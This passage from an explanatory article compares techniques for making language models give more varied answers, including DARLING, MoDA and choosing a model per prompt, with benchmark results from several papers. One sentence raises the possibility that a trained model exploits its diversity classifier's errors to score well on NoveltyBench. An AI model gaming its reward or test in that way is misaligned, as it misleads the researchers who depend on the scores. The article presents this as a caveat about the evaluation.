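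Suppose six of the eight answers compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a loom, and all have a quality score of 0.8. A river answer differs from two of the other seven, so its reward is 0.8 × 2/7 ≈ 0.23. The thief answer differs from all seven, so its reward is the full 0.8. A useless answer gets no reward, however unusual it is. But a thief answer with a quality score of only 0.4 would still get a larger reward than a river answer with 0.8, so the method can sacrifice some quality for variety.

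In practice, quality rose. Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts, with DARLING and with ordinary GRPO. They counted distinct answers with *NoveltyBench* and used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with a standard set.

| Model and measure | Before | Ordinary GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, distinct answers out of ten | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
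| Llama 3.3 70B, distinct answers out of ten | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, win rate | 44.6% | 73.3% | 80.4% |

DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety in the small model, but it gave the large one variety that the released model did not have. The count of distinct answers is not a fully independent test, however, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as *NoveltyBench*'s. A model that learned to exploit their classifier's mistakes could therefore also score well on the benchmark.

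One of the paper's examples shows both the benefit and a possible drawback. A user wanted a single suggestion for where to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model suggested Amazon four times out of four. After DARLING, it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but every answer included a long justification.

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports less favourable results from retraining Qwen3-8B with DARLING. With the original training data, the estimated effective number of different answers rose only from 2.0 to 2.5, and the average score on seven general tests stayed at about 63%. With another mix of data, the effective number rose to 3.1 but the test score fell to 58%.

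*Forty Shades of Blue* describes MoDA, a method that trains one model to answer under six numbered roles. The prompt specifies the role only with a line such as "You are role 3", and the model learns in training how the roles should differ. An answer earns a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five answers, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on what the original model wrote for the same prompt. Users who want one ordinary answer leave out the role. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to vary its answers on demand, and finds that this preserves diversity during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

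MoDA increased variety on *NoveltyBench* for every model tested, but its effect on quality was inconsistent:

| Model | Effective number of different answers | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 2.4 → 4.2 | 4.6 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 2.7 → 7.6 | 4.9 → 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 → 3.8 | 4.8 → 6.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.1 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 2.7 |

The largest gain in variety came with a clear loss of quality. On a task that asked for future scientific papers, Qwen without reasoning gained almost no variety and still lost a little quality.

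The paper also reports that MoDA improves general ability, raising Qwen's average on the seven tests from 62.9% to 73.2%. Some of these gains probably come from better formatting. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the scoring program must have been rejecting many answers for reasons other than lack of knowledge.

Access to the weights clearly mattered here, because giving the untrained Qwen model the same numbered roles helped much less. MoDA's embedding diversity was 77% higher than that model's.

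### Choosing a different model for each question

People can also choose among unmodified models. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared 18 open-weight models from four families and found that the model that gave the best set of answers varied by prompt. The best model on average, a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, scored 23.8% on their measure of distinct, high-quality answers. Picking the best model for each prompt in hindsight would have scored 33.0%.

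A small program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain. It used each model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights. A version that used a general text encoder instead reached 25.7% and did better than the first version on a second set of prompts, so access to the weights added little.

Spreading the work over many models added little variety. In a small test with ten prompts, one randomly chosen model gave an average of 35.9 distinct answers out of 50, and 18 models sharing the 50 answers gave 36.6. Average quality rose from 3.2 to 3.7. The test favours a single model, because a model writing one long list can see its earlier answers and avoid them, while 18 models writing short lists can all begin with the same obvious ones. Still, the result suggests that one open model with a good prompt can produce about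 as many distinct ideas as a simple pool of 18.

### What people have done with the weights

Fairly small groups can use these training methods. Meta published DARLING's code, MoDA's training runs on four graphics processors, and the survey experiments trained only a small set of added weights. Open release also made much of this research possible, because outsiders could not have retrained a closed model to test a new reward. Developers of closed models can now use the same methods, so their models could benefit too.

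There is much less evidence that people who adapt open models use these methods. Many popular derivatives only compress a model, and labels and download counts don't show whether anyone trained the rest for variety. Someone who improves an open model in the usual way, by training it for quality, may well make its output narrower. Training with GRPO, for example, reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08.

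Community models for fiction and role-play are the most likely exception, because their users have good reason to dislike repetition. The closest evidence is discouraging but limited. Kong and colleagues found that two uncensored community models did not reliably widen closed conversations, but their tests measured how far a long conversation drifts, not how many different stories a model writes from one premise. Running *NoveltyBench* on popular fiction models and the models they were built from would be an easy way to check for that kind of variety, since its prompts and classifier are public.

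Base models remain available for several important families. Meta released them for Llama 3, Alibaba for Qwen2.5 and some sizes of Qwen3, and the Allen Institute for Olmo 3. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used a base version of GLM 4.5. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, so they don't show that the developers of the strongest open models still release base versions. If a developer releases only the finished assistant, people can still retrain it with DARLING or MoDA, but they can't go back to the model as it was before post-training.
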